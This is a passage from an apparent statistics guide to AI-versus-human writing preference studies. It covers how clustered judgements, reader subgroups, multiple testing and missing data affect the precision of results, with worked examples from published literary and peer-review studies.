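| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 49% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 48% |

Across the quiz's five text pairs, the average preference for AI is 51.2%. If every reader judged all five pairs, the quiz collected about 430,000 judgements. Treating these as independent gives a standard error of less than 0.1 percentage points, which would make the preference for AI highly significant. But the five results have a standard deviation of 8 points, so the standard error across text pairs is 3.6 points. With only five results, the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 61%. Leaving out the Sagan pair reduces the average to just under 48%.

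Both standard errors are correct, but they apply to different claims. The smaller one is for claims about these five pairs, and it is small enough to leave no doubt that the quiz's readers preferred Claude's passage to Sagan's. Any claim about how AI prose compares with published prose in general needs the larger one, because the 430,000 judgements then give only about as much information as 190 independent ones. Adding another 86,000 readers would barely change that number. If other text pairs vary as much as these do, reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 65 pairs.

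The variation between the five pairs corresponds to a ρ of about 0.026, close to the 0.030 in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* A correlation this small removes about a fifth of the information when each text pair has ten raters, and nearly all of it when each has 86,000. Even the wider interval is optimistic, because it treats five passages chosen by journalists as a random sample.

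SmarterX's headline result is that 54% of readers preferred the AI passages, which does not match the 51.2% average. The 54% may be the share of readers who chose the AI passage at least three times out of five. It would then describe readers' choices on this particular set of texts and be even harder to generalise from.

Adding readers also cannot correct a flaw that affects all of them. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read considers the quiz a deeply defective experiment and argues that people in such tests often pick the passage they believe a human wrote. If Read is right, the splits partly reflect readers' guesses about authorship, and a larger audience would only make the measurement of those guesses more precise.

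### Shared texts and double questions

Reusing a text saves money, but the results of the pairs that share it are then not independent. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, each AI excerpt from the models with extra training appeared in three of the 90 text pairs. If the results for pairs that share an excerpt correlate at 0.2, the 90 pairs give about as much information as 64 pairs with no text in common.

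Sharing texts can also make some comparisons more precise. Suppose the same human stories compete against both model A and model B. An excellent story raises the human writer's win rate against both models, so the average of the two win rates becomes less precise. But the story's quality largely cancels out of the difference between the two win rates, which becomes more precise. A team that wants to compare two models by their results against a human writer should therefore use the same human texts for both, and account in its analysis for which text appeared in each comparison. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) reviews models for dependent comparisons, including extensions of the Bradley–Terry model.

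Asking two questions about a text pair has similar consequences. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), one annotator compared the texts in each of 30 pairs on how well they followed the instructions and, separately, on overall quality, giving 60 answers. If researchers pooled these and the two answers correlated at 0.5, the 60 would provide as much information as 40 independent answers. Analysing each question separately is usually better, since the answers mean different things. To test whether an author's advantage is larger on one question than on the other, researchers should directly compare each rater's two answers about the same pair. Treating the answers as independent would usually make that test too cautious.

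### Analysing judgements from a small group of raters

The most transparent remedy is to average each rater's judgements into one win rate, then use an ordinary t-test to check whether the mean of these win rates differs from 50%. In the invented study, at ρ = 0.1, the 24 raters would need to choose the human writer over model A about 61% of the time for a significant result, barely more than the 60% needed with independent judgements. The six specialists, with five judgements each, would need about 78%, compared with 70% if their 30 judgements were independent.

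Averaging each rater's judgements accounts for differences between raters, but not for the dependence that arises when several raters judge the same text. Steen and Markert therefore recommend planning separate blocks, in which one group of raters judges one set of texts and nobody works on two blocks. The block averages are then independent of each other. A crowdsourced study that lets people judge as many texts as they like will rarely produce such blocks.

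A permutation test avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution. For every possible combination of raters, it reverses all of those raters' choices, then checks how often the result is at least as lopsided as the real one. With six raters there are 64 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. The minimum is 0.0625 with five raters and 0.25 with three, so a study with five or fewer raters cannot reach significance at the 5% level, however many judgements it collects. This limit is strict but reasonable, because agreement among three people is weak evidence about readers in general.

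Cluster-robust standard errors keep the individual judgements and correct the variance instead. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula by Miller that starts with the ordinary variance and adds

(1/n²) × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ)

where y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, ȳ is the overall win rate, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different judgements in the same cluster. If raters are consistent, two judgements by one person tend to lie on the same side of the average, so most of the products are positive and the variance grows. Analysts do not need to know ρ.

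This formula underestimates the variance when there are few clusters, because it measures deviations from an average computed from those same clusters. With six equally active raters, the estimate is about 17% too small. The CR2 correction rescales the deviations to remove this bias. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) describes a further adjustment by Bell and McCaffrey, which replaces the normal distribution with a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom depend on how evenly the clusters contribute.

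With 24 equally active raters, there are 23 degrees of freedom. If six raters make 25 judgements each and the rest make five each, the adjustment leaves about 13 degrees of freedom, as if there were only 14 equally active raters. Reporting "24 clusters" would hide this loss. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) lists having a few very large clusters as one of the two main situations in which standard methods go wrong.

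Two-way clustering accounts for correlation within raters and within text pairs at the same time. It adds the variance clustered by rater to the variance clustered by text pair, then subtracts the ordinary variance, which would otherwise be counted twice. If 24 raters share 12 text pairs and both correlations are 0.1, the design effects are 1.4 and 1.9, and the combined one is 1.4 + 1.9 − 1 = 2.3. The method needs a reasonable number of both raters and text pairs, and in small samples it can produce a negative variance. When it fails, the larger of the two one-way standard errors is a safer choice.

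A bootstrap estimates the variation by drawing clusters at random, with replacement, and recalculating the win rate each time. The choice of cluster can change which results are significant. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, resampling text pairs alone gave significant preferences in 10 of 18 combinations of model comparison and question. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on overall preference in at least 99.9% of those resamples, but that preference was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for variation between annotators.

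Resampling whole raters corrects this but, like the uncorrected robust formula, understates the variance when there are few raters. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, recommends routinely using two improvements. One is a jackknife standard error, which is based on how much the estimate changes when each cluster is left out in turn. The other is the restricted wild cluster bootstrap, which assumes no effect and randomly reverses the sign of whole clusters' residuals. This bootstrap also becomes less reliable with few clusters, as *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* notes, so it cannot make up for having only three raters.

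Mixed-effects models are more flexible. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* used the form

log odds that annotator a prefers the reasoning model in text pair i = β₀ + uᵢ + vₐ

where β₀ is the overall preference, uᵢ is the text pair's own effect and vₐ is the annotator's. The model handles unequal numbers of judgements without further adjustment and gives prolific raters less weight per judgement. *PLURAL* (2026) used a similar model for a blind comparison by participants in India, Brazil and Japan, with an extra random effect for country. It found a 66% preference for the new model over the unmodified one. The random effect for country is the weak part of this analysis, because three countries say very little about how much countries vary.

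The same weakness affects small groups of raters. The software may estimate the variation between raters as zero, and the model then gives the same narrow interval as an analysis that ignores raters. Its p-values also usually rely on a normal distribution, which makes them too small when there are only a handful of raters. The model's overall preference is that of a typical rater reading a typical text pair, and it is further from 50% than the average win rate. If the rater and text effects have a combined variance of 1 on the log-odds scale, a 66% preference in the model corresponds to an average win rate of about 64%.

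Comparisons between groups of raters need the most care, because collecting more judgements from the same raters does not add raters to a group. *Who and What?* (2026) re-ran an earlier analysis of annotators' ratings that had allowed for differences between items but not between annotators. The earlier analysis had found a difference of −0.23 for non-binary annotators (standard error 0.060, p = 0.0001). Adding annotator effects barely changed the estimate, but raised the standard error to 0.215 and the p-value to 0.29.

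In the invented study, a comparison between specialists and general readers likewise depends on six specialists. When one group has few clusters, *Cluster-Robust Inference* suggests checking the result with randomisation inference. Here that means assigning the label "specialist" to each of the 134,596 possible sets of six raters and counting how often the gap between the groups is at least as large as the real one. The raters were not randomly assigned to their profession, so the test can show that the groups differ but not that training is the reason.

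For the invented study's main comparisons, a mixed-effects model with random effects for raters and text pairs is a sensible first choice, with a t-test on raters' averages as a check. If the model shows a preference but the t-test does not, researchers should look at each rater's win rate before reporting the preference, because two or three people may account for most of it.

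## Small reader subgroups in a study of human and AI literary prose

Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of literary excerpts compares a small group of experts with a much larger group of general readers. Its two versions used the same experts but very different numbers of general readers. The earlier version reported that the two groups agreed once a model had been trained on a target author's books, but the revision reported that they differed. Greater statistical power explains only a small part of that change.

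### Design and main results

The 28 experts wrote the human excerpts and also judged them, though nobody judged their own. For each of the 50 target authors, three experts wrote excerpts in that author's style. In the prompted condition, readers compared each human excerpt with one by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the fine-tuned condition, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living target authors.

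Three experts judged each of the 150 prompted and 90 fine-tuned text pairs on both quality and style, alongside 19 general readers for the prompted pairs and 21 for the fine-tuned ones. The total is

2 × (150 × 22 + 90 × 24) = 10,920 judgements

Experts supplied 1,440 of these, or 13%. The average expert made about 51 judgements and the average general reader about 18.

| Condition and question | Experts: odds ratio | Experts: AI win rate | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: AI win rate |
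|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |

Experts clearly preferred the human excerpts to the prompted models' excerpts. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI excerpts on both questions.

The prompted figures average results for three models, and the experts' preferences differed by model. On quality, experts chose GPT-4o's and Gemini's excerpts 19% of the time each and Claude's 43% of the time, with an interval of 33% to 54% for Claude. Each figure comes from 150 expert judgements. The experts' preference for human writing is therefore well established against GPT-4o and Gemini but uncertain against Claude. The three models were also compared with different human excerpts, so some of the gap between them may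 reflect differences in the quality of those excerpts.

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than the win rates do. Experts chose the fine-tuned excerpt on style 74% of the time, or odds of 2.86 to 1. The published figure of 8.16 is the square of 2.86, because the regression used two rows per judgement. A reader could easily take 8.16 to mean that experts chose the AI excerpt eight times for every time they chose the human one, a win rate of 89%. Likewise, the "six- to eight-fold" expert preference for human writing in the prompted condition amounts to about two and a half human choices for each AI choice. The win rate for each of these odds ratios is its square root divided by one plus that square root.

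### How precise the expert results are

The table compares two sets of standard errors for the experts' log odds of choosing the human excerpt. The published set uses the CR2 correction and allows for correlation between judgements by the same reader. The other set treats all judgements as independent.

| Condition and question | Expert judgements | Published standard error | Standard error if independent | Ratio of variances |
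|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, style | 450 | 0.148 | 0.104 | 2.0 |
| Prompted, quality | 450 | 0.174 | 0.106 | 2.7 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 270 | 0.141 | 0.139 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 270 | 0.122 | 0.123 | 1.0 |

The 450 expert judgements of quality in the prompted condition carry about as much information as 166 independent ones. Some experts evidently disliked the prompted excerpts much more than others did. With about 16 judgements per expert, the variance ratio of 2.7 implies an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.11, close to the 0.1 assumed for the invented study.

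The fine-tuned condition shows no such inflation, but this is limited evidence of agreement because a variance estimate from 28 people is noisy. The true ratio for quality could plausibly be between about 0.6 and 1.8.

These standard errors also leave out variation between text pairs. Experts who read the same fine-tuned pair usually agreed about its quality, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.67. For choices between two options, this kappa is close to the intraclass correlation for text pairs. With three experts per pair, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.67 = 2.34, so the 270 judgements are equivalent to about 115 independent ones.

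The experts' 58% preference for fine-tuned AI on quality has a published interval of 52% to 64% and a p-value of 0.010. Adjusting for text pairs widens the interval to about 49% to 67% and raises the p-value to about 0.1, so the preference is no longer statistically significant. Each AI excerpt also appears in three pairs, and accounting for that would widen the interval further. The published result is sound for these 90 text pairs, but it is much less certain how experts would judge other fine-tuned excerpts.

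The other main results are better supported. The experts' 74% preference on style remains about six standard errors from an even split after the same adjustment. General readers agreed with one another much less about quality (kappa 0.12), but 21 of them judged each fine-tuned pair, so the design effect is about 3.4. Their 1,890 judgements therefore carry as much information as about 560 independent ones, which is easily enough to establish a 70% preference.

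Chakrabarty and colleagues had planned to account for some of this variation with a mixed-effects model that included random intercepts for readers and prompts. They abandoned it because the software often failed to converge or warned of singular fits, meaning it estimated some of the variances as zero. The two-row format may have caused the warnings, because it leaves no variation for the random intercepts to capture.

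### Why the gap between experts and general readers appeared

The earlier version had the same 28 experts but only 131 general readers, five for each text pair, and 3,840 judgements in all. The table compares its results for the fine-tuned condition with the revision's. The gap is the general readers' AI win rate minus the experts'.

| Fine-tuned condition | Earlier version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
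| General readers | 131 | 516 |
| General judgements per question | 450 | 1,890 |
| Gap on style | 0 points (p = 0.97) | 6 points (p = 0.021) |
| Gap on quality | 3 points (p = 0.41) | 12 points (p < 0.0001) |

The earlier version concluded from the two non-significant results that fine-tuning produces text that "both expert and lay readers find equally compelling". The data did not support this. The 95% interval for the gap on quality ran from about −4 to +10 points, so general readers might have favoured the AI excerpts by 10 points more than experts did. Showing that the groups agreed would have required an equivalence test.

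The extra readers improved precision very little, so greater statistical power probably doesn't explain why the gap was detected only in the revision. For quality, the standard error of the interaction (the difference between the groups' log odds ratios) was 0.314 in the earlier version and about 0.266 in the revision. Quadrupling the general judgements reduced it by only 15% because most of the uncertainty came from the experts, whose number had not changed.

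If the estimates had stayed the same, the differences in quality and style would not have been statistically significant in the revision either. The p-value for quality would have fallen only from 0.41 to about 0.33, and the p-value for style would have stayed above 0.9.

The change came from the general readers, whose AI win rate rose from 61% to 70% on quality and from 74% to 80% on style. If the revision kept all the original judgements, the added readers must have chosen the AI excerpts about 73% of the time on quality and 82% on style. The 12-point difference on quality between the added and original general readers is as large as the revision's gap between general readers and experts. If the judgements are independent, that difference is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

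Different recruitment, stricter screening or a different period could each cause such a shift. Until someone identifies the cause, the revision's result is good evidence that the experts differed from these general readers on quality. It is weaker evidence that experts differ from other general readers, because a third batch might answer differently again. Researchers who add raters to a finished study should compare the new raters with the old before pooling them.

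The gap on style is the less certain of the two. The interaction tests were not in the preregistered plan, and the researchers had already published the result of one test when they ran the second. Given either problem, a p-value of 0.021 is weak evidence. The p-value also ignores variation between text pairs. Allowing for that variation would raise it to about 0.15 if the two groups' reactions to individual texts were unrelated. The true figure is probably lower, because the groups judged the same texts and a strong excerpt would tend to impress both.

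None of this affects the prompted condition, where the gap was highly significant in both versions. In the revision, it was about 22 points on style and 30 on quality.

### Testing a difference between groups

A common mistake is to test each group separately and compare the p-values. Suppose that in the invented study, specialists prefer the human writer to model A in 21 of 30 judgements (70%), and general readers do so in 54 of 90 (60%). The first result is significant (p ≈ 0.04) and the second is not (p ≈ 0.07), but this doesn't justify reporting that only specialists prefer human writing. The difference between the groups is 10 points with a standard error of 9.8 (p ≈ 0.3), which is almost no evidence that they differ.

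One can also make the reverse mistake of assuming that two groups do not differ because both have significant preferences. In the fine-tuned condition, both groups significantly preferred the AI excerpts on quality, but the revision found a clear gap between the groups.

The correct test estimates the gap itself. With one row per judgement, a simple regression is enough:

log odds that the human writer wins = β₀ + β₁ × specialist

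Here "specialist" is 1 for a specialist and 0 for a general reader, so β₁ is the difference in log odds between the two groups. Its standard error should account for repeated judgements by the same rater. If the study covers several author pairs, the regression should let the gap differ between them. Chakrabarty and colleagues did this for the three prompted models, then tested all three gaps together.

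A gap takes much more data to detect than an overall preference. If a share f of n judgements comes from the smaller group, the earlier formula for the difference between two win rates gives the gap a variance of

¼ × 1/(f(1 − f)n)

This is 1/(f(1 − f)) times the variance of the overall win rate. The factor is 4 when the groups are equal and grows as the smaller group shrinks.

| Smaller group's share | Variance relative to overall win rate | Judgements to detect a 10-point gap | Judgements to detect a 5-point gap |
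|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 785 | 3,140 |
| 25%, as in the invented study | 5.3 | 1,050 | 4,190 |
| 12.5%, as in the fine-tuned condition | 9.1 | 1,790 | 7,180 |

All these figures assume independent judgements and 80% power. Detecting an overall margin of 10 points takes only 197 judgements. Gaps between groups are often smaller than the overall preference, so they need even more judgements. With equal groups, a gap half the size of the overall margin takes 16 times as many judgements to detect as the margin itself.

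In the invented study's comparison of the human writer with model A, 30 specialist and 90 general judgements are enough to reliably detect only a gap of about 30 points or more between the two groups. Allowing for differences between raters at ρ = 0.1 raises that threshold to 35. Even with unlimited general readers, it would be 26 points without that allowance, because there would still be only 30 specialist judgements. A team that wants to compare the groups should spend its money on more specialist judgements, preferably from new specialists rather than the same six.

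### Pooled rates follow the larger group

A pooled win rate can hide a gap between groups and even reverse the result. On quality in the prompted condition, experts chose the AI excerpts 27% of the time and general readers 57%. Experts made only 3 of every 22 judgements, so the pooled rate is 53%. If the 3,300 judgements were treated as independent, this would be a statistically significant preference for AI. Weighting the two groups equally gives 42%, a preference for human writing.

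Neither average describes experts or general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues separate the groups in their main results but pool them in the results for each of the 30 target authors in the fine-tuned condition. Each of those results combines 9 judgements from experts with 63 from general readers, so general readers have 87.5% of the weight.

In the earlier version, each result had the same 9 expert judgements but only 15 general ones. For excerpts in the style of Ian McEwan, readers preferred the AI on quality in 7 of 24 judgements, or 29%, the lowest rate of any target author. In the revision, which used the same excerpts and experts, the figure was 37 of 72, or 51%. The number of target authors for whom readers preferred the AI in more than half the quality judgements rose from 23 to 28.

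Each target author's result also depends on a single AI excerpt. The published intervals are calculated as if the 72 judgements were independent, and they do not account for the chance that the model would have written a better or worse excerpt on another attempt. If an excerpt did poorly, the data cannot show whether the author's style is hard to imitate or the model happened to write a weak excerpt.

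Readers chose the AI excerpt as more faithful to Tony Tulathimutte's style in only 13 of 72 judgements (18%), a far lower share than for any other target author. In *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2026), Dhillon suggested that this was because Tulathimutte has written few books, which gave the model little to learn from, and because the writing relies on transgressive humour and sudden changes of tone.

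Both explanations are plausible, but the study cannot confirm either. Across the 30 target authors, the AI's win rate on style rose by 0.9 points for each additional million tokens (word fragments) of training text, with an interval from −1.9 to 3.7. The amount of training text ranged from under 1 million tokens to almost 11 million, so the result is consistent with either no effect or a large one. Testing several new excerpts in Tulathimutte's style would show whether the failure repeats.

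### Many subgroups at once

With 30 target authors and two questions, the study has 60 subgroup results. If readers had no preference in any of them, about three would still be significant at the 5% level. With only 10 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report, using separate 95% intervals, that the fine-tuned models significantly beat the human writers for 26 target authors on style and 21 on quality. Holm's method, which they used to correct their main comparisons for multiple testing, also works here. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/60, the second with 0.05/59 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With this correction applied to exact tests on the published counts, the models' advantage remains significant for 23 target authors on style and 13 on quality.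 Tulathimutte's result in favour of the human writers also remains significant.

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive, which is strict for an exploratory list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. At 5%, it keeps all 26 and all 21 results. A study should use Holm's method if it singles out one target author for discussion, but Benjamini–Hochberg is reasonable for describing the general pattern. Neither method corrects for having only one AI excerpt per target author.

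The list of comparisons should include every subgroup the researchers examined, even those they left out of the paper, and every question they asked about the same texts. Experts' answers on quality and style correlated at 0.64 in the prompted condition and 0.39 after fine-tuning, so the second question is only partly a new test. Holm's method remains valid when tests are correlated, though it becomes stricter than necessary.

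### Partial pooling and a cell of nine judgements

Correcting p-values reduces false positives but leaves the estimates themselves as noisy as before. Partial pooling improves the estimates by pulling each small group towards the overall mean, more strongly when the group has fewer judgements. For a win rate, a simple version is

(k + mμ)/(n + m)

where k is the number of wins in n judgements, μ is the overall win rate and m is the weight of the overall rate, expressed in judgements. If the groups' true win rates have a standard deviation of τ, then m = μ(1 − μ)/τ² − 1. When groups differ little, τ is small, m is large and the estimates move close to the mean.

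The published tables reveal one expert cell exactly. In the earlier version, all 24 judgements on style for Roxane Gay favoured the AI excerpt, so all nine expert judgements must have done so. The raw estimate of the experts' AI win rate is 100%, which nobody should believe. Across all target authors, experts chose the fine-tuned excerpt on style 74% of the time. The pooled rates for the 30 target authors have a standard deviation of about 17 points after removing sampling noise. If experts vary by the same amount, m is 0.74 × 0.26/0.17² − 1, or about 5.6. The estimate becomes

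(9 + 5.6 × 0.74)/(9 + 5.6) ≈ 90%

with an interval from about 71% to 99%. If dependence between the nine judgements makes them worth only five, the estimate is 86%.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also adjust each target-author rate by adding half a win and half a loss. This pulls the rates towards 50% rather than the group's mean, and hardly changes most of them. Nine wins out of nine becomes 95%.

For Tulathimutte, readers chose the AI excerpt on style in only 4 of 24 judgements in the earlier version, so experts, who made nine of these judgements, chose it between zero and four times. Partial pooling changes the possible expert rate from 0%–44% to 28%–56%. This may move the estimate too far toward the mean. The method assumes that target authors vary smoothly around the mean, but Tulathimutte's pooled result is so far from the others that it may not belong to the same distribution. Reporting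 the raw count next to the estimate would be sensible.

Later data allow an informal check of the method on McEwan's quality result. Applied to the earlier version's 30 quality results, the method would have raised McEwan's rate from 29% to about 42%. In the revision, his rate was 51%, while the average for all target authors rose from 60% to 68%. The adjusted figure was clearly the better forecast, as expected for the lowest of 30 noisy results, which is usually low partly by bad luck.

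Partial pooling needs enough groups to estimate how much they vary. Thirty target authors are enough for a rough estimate, but the two reader groups, experts and general readers, are too few. For these, it is better to report each group's win rate and the difference between the two rates, all with uncertainty intervals.

### What larger groups of raters add

The same limits apply to studies with more varied raters. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), judges compared AI answers to adversarial prompts with versions revised to reduce harm, and preferred the revised versions 66.8% of the time. Compared with native English speakers, the odds of preferring the revised version were 50% lower for people whose first language was South Asian, 30% lower for those whose first language was Latin-based, and 40% higher for a mixed "others" group.

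The study found no statistically significant evidence that language, location or experience affected the overall preference. But these odds ratios are not small. If native English speakers preferred the revised answers about 67% of the time, a group with 50% lower odds would be evenly split. That 17-point gap would matter to anyone deploying such a system, so the result is better described as inconclusive than as evidence that the groups agree. Intervals for each language group would show how large a gap remains possible.

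*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) builds subgroups into the ranking itself. Its model extends Bradley–Terry to allow ties, and gives each language model a baseline strength plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and political group. The predicted advantage of model i over model j for a particular rater is

(θᵢ − θⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/√3

where θ is baseline strength and u is the sum of the three adjustments for that rater. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three characteristics on the same scale as the effect of one. If a characteristic is unknown, its adjustment is zero.

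The model adds the adjustments together, so it needs only one for each age group, ethnic group and political group, instead of one for every combination. This greatly reduces the data required, but the model cannot represent preferences specific to one combination. For example, it cannot represent a preference among young conservatives that differs from the sum of the adjustments for young readers and for conservatives.

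After fitting the model, the researchers weight the groups by their census shares. This prevents the group that supplied the most judgements from dominating the ranking. A literary study could do the same if it had a clear target population, such as a publisher's readers. But weighting does not make a small group's estimate more precise.

Even large datasets can leave few raters in each subgroup. D3code, one of the collections that Pandita and colleagues resampled, has offensiveness labels from 4,309 raters in 21 countries. If the raters are evenly spread, that is about 205 per country, and about 34 per subgroup after a further split by two genders and three age bands. The researchers needed 10,000 labels to tell a good model from a deliberately worsened one by accuracy, even without splitting raters into subgroups or tracking which rater gave which label.

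Researchers can also look for subgroups in the judgements themselves. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, two analyses grouped seven readers by which qualities of a story influenced their choices, and both produced the same groups. The researchers declined to describe these groups as types of reader in the wider population. Their caution was justified, because even the main preferences depended heavily on who the seven readers were. A mixed-effects model gave 11 significant results, but only five remained significant when the researchers resampled readers.

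## Missing judgements, ties and exclusions

Most preference studies end with fewer usable judgements than planned. Losing a fifth of the judgements on an author pair barely reduces power, but it can shift the win rate by more than 10 points if the raters who didn't answer would have chosen differently from those who did. Ties are a separate problem because the rater has answered, but the analyst must decide how to count the answer.

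### Why a judgement is absent

A judgement may be missing because it was never scheduled, the rater skipped it, the rater left the study, or a quality check removed it. Unscheduled judgements are usually harmless. For example, Chakrabarty and colleagues never asked experts to judge their own writing, and this rule did not depend on what anyone would choose. Skips, departures and exclusions are riskier because they usually come after a rater has seen the texts.

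Analysts classify missing judgements with a scheme based on the statistician Donald Rubin's 1976 work. Judgements are *missing completely at random* if the chance of losing one is unrelated to the rater, the texts or the choice, as when a server fault deletes every twentieth response. The remaining judgements can then be treated as a random sample of the full set.

Judgements are *missing at random* if the chance of losing one depends only on things the researchers recorded. Suppose raters abandon longer text pairs more often. An analysis that accounts for length removes the resulting bias if the researchers know each pair's length and the raters who gave up on long pairs would have chosen the model as often as those who finished them.

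Judgements are *missing not at random* if the chance of losing one depends on the choice it would have recorded, even among judgements that match on everything recorded. For example, raters might abandon a long pair mainly when the model's text bores them, which would inflate the model's win rate.

The data can show that judgements are not missing completely at random, for example if raters skip a third of the long pairs and few of the short ones. They cannot show whether length explains all the missing judgements, because raters may also have skipped pairs for reasons related to the choices they would have made, which nobody recorded. Asking raters why they skipped a pair or left the study provides some evidence about those reasons.

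### What 12 missing judgements can do

Suppose a study assigns 60 judgements comparing a model's text with a human writer's. Raters complete 48 and favour the model in 30, so its observed win rate is 62.5%. The smaller sample slightly raises the lowest win rate that the study can reliably detect, from 68% to 70%.

The possible bias is larger. If m is the share of judgements missing, the win rate in the full set is

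(1 − m) × observed rate + m × rate among the missing judgements

Here m is 0.2. If 40% of the missing judgements had favoured the model, the full rate would be 58%. It would be 50% (30/60) if all 12 had gone against the model and 70% (42/60) if all 12 had gone in its favour.

The gap between these worst-case bounds always equals the share of judgements missing. A study with 6,000 judgements assigned and 4,800 given would also have bounds 20 points apart. In the small study, sampling error widens the range further, giving an interval from about 37% to 82%. Ignoring the missing judgements would give an interval from 49% to 76%.

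The extremes are rarely plausible, so it helps to ask how much the missing choices would have to differ from the recorded ones to change the conclusion. Suppose raters favoured the model in 36 of 48 recorded judgements (75%), and another 12 judgements are missing. The preference would remain significant across all 60 if at least three of the missing 12 would have favoured the model. A reader can then decide whether fewer than three is believable, given the 75% share in the recorded judgements.

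### Remedies and what they assume

The simplest approach is to analyse the recorded judgements and ignore the missing ones. This is unbiased if judgements are missing completely at random. A stricter version keeps only raters who finished every judgement, which wastes data. If each of a rater's 10 judgements independently has a 5% chance of being missing, this version discards about 40% of raters.

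Inverse-probability weighting gives more weight to the kinds of judgement that raters often failed to give. Suppose 30 of the 60 assigned judgements were on short text pairs and 30 were on long ones. Raters gave 28 of the short-pair judgements, with 20 wins for the model, and 20 of the long-pair judgements, with 10 wins. Each short-pair judgement is weighted by 30/28 and each long-pair judgement by 30/20. Weighting lowers the model's win rate from 62.5% to 61%, and the 48 weighted judgements give about as much precision as 47 equally weighted ones.

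Weighting works less well when a category has very few judgements. If a study assigned five short pairs and five long ones, and raters judged all the short pairs but only one long pair, that single judgement would count five times. The weighted estimate from all six judgements would be about as precise as one from three equally weighted judgements.

Mixed-effects models use every recorded judgement and can account for recorded characteristics such as length. They work less well when raters' tastes affect who drops out. Suppose 12 raters choose the model's text 70% of the time and another 12 choose it 40% of the time. Each is meant to make 10 judgements, but the 12 who like the model's text less drop out after five. The pooled win rate is then 108/180, or 60%, instead of the 55% expected if everyone had finished.

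Averaging the individual raters' win rates recovers the 55%, provided that each rater's recorded judgements resemble the missing ones. A mixed-effects model would give about 58%, because it gives less weight to raters with fewer judgements and treats taste as unrelated to how many judgements a rater makes.

Multiple imputation fills the gaps instead. Software predicts the probability of each missing choice from the same rater's other choices and other raters' choices on the same text pair. It then draws a choice at random with that probability and repeats the process to produce perhaps 20 complete datasets. The analyst averages the 20 win rates and calculates the variance as

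W + (1 + 1/M) × B

where M is the number of datasets, W is the average variance within a dataset, and B is the variance between their win rates. The prediction has to include rater and text effects. Otherwise the imputed choices look like answers from unrelated people, and the standard error is too small.

If only choices are missing, multiple imputation relies on much the same assumptions as a mixed-effects model and gives much the same answer. It is more useful when raters answered one question about a text pair and skipped another, because the answer they gave helps predict the missing one.

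| Method | What has to be true | Use with 10 to 40 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded judgements only | Missing choices would have split like the recorded ones | Reasonable, if reported with bounds |
| Inverse-probability weights | Recorded characteristics explain the loss | Two or three broad categories at most |
| Mixed-effects model | The recorded data and the model's rater and text effects explain the loss | Only as part of a model of the whole study |
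| Multiple imputation | Much the same as for the mixed-effects model | Only as part of a model of the whole study, usually with little gain |
| Worst-case bounds | Nothing about the missing choices | Always possible, but often wide |

The recorded win rate with its worst-case bounds is usually the best choice for a comparison with 10 to 40 judgements. Each missing judgement widens the bounds by 10 percentage points if the study assigned 10 judgements, and by 2.5 if it assigned 40.

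Bounds are too wide to be of much use when half the data are missing. Im and Färber (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, asked computer scientists to edit 92 research-paper summaries that GPT-4o-mini had simplified, and they completed 47. For any yes-or-no measure of the edited summaries, the lowest and highest possible rates for all 92 would be 49 percentage points apart. If the editors tended to leave the hardest summaries unfinished, the 47 are not typical of the full set.

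### Unequal losses in a study of peer reviewers

The share of judgements lost can also differ between authors and between questions. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They rated most criticisms one at a time instead of choosing between two, but comparing the reviewers raises the same problem.

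The main measure was the share of a reviewer's criticisms that were correct, significant and well evidenced, averaged across papers. The human reviewers and Gemini 3.0 Pro had results for all 82 papers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were each missing results for one paper, a different one in each case, so a direct comparison between them covers 80 papers.

GPT-5.2 averaged 60.0% and Claude 53.1%, a gap of 6.9 points. On the 80 papers they shared, the gap was 8.0 points. Two papers could make this much difference because the AI reviewers made at most five criticisms of each paper, so one paper's score could easily be 0% or 100%. The 8.0-point gap is the better figure because it compares the two models on the same papers. Whatever the results on the two missing papers, the gap across all 82 would be between 5.4 and 10.2 points.

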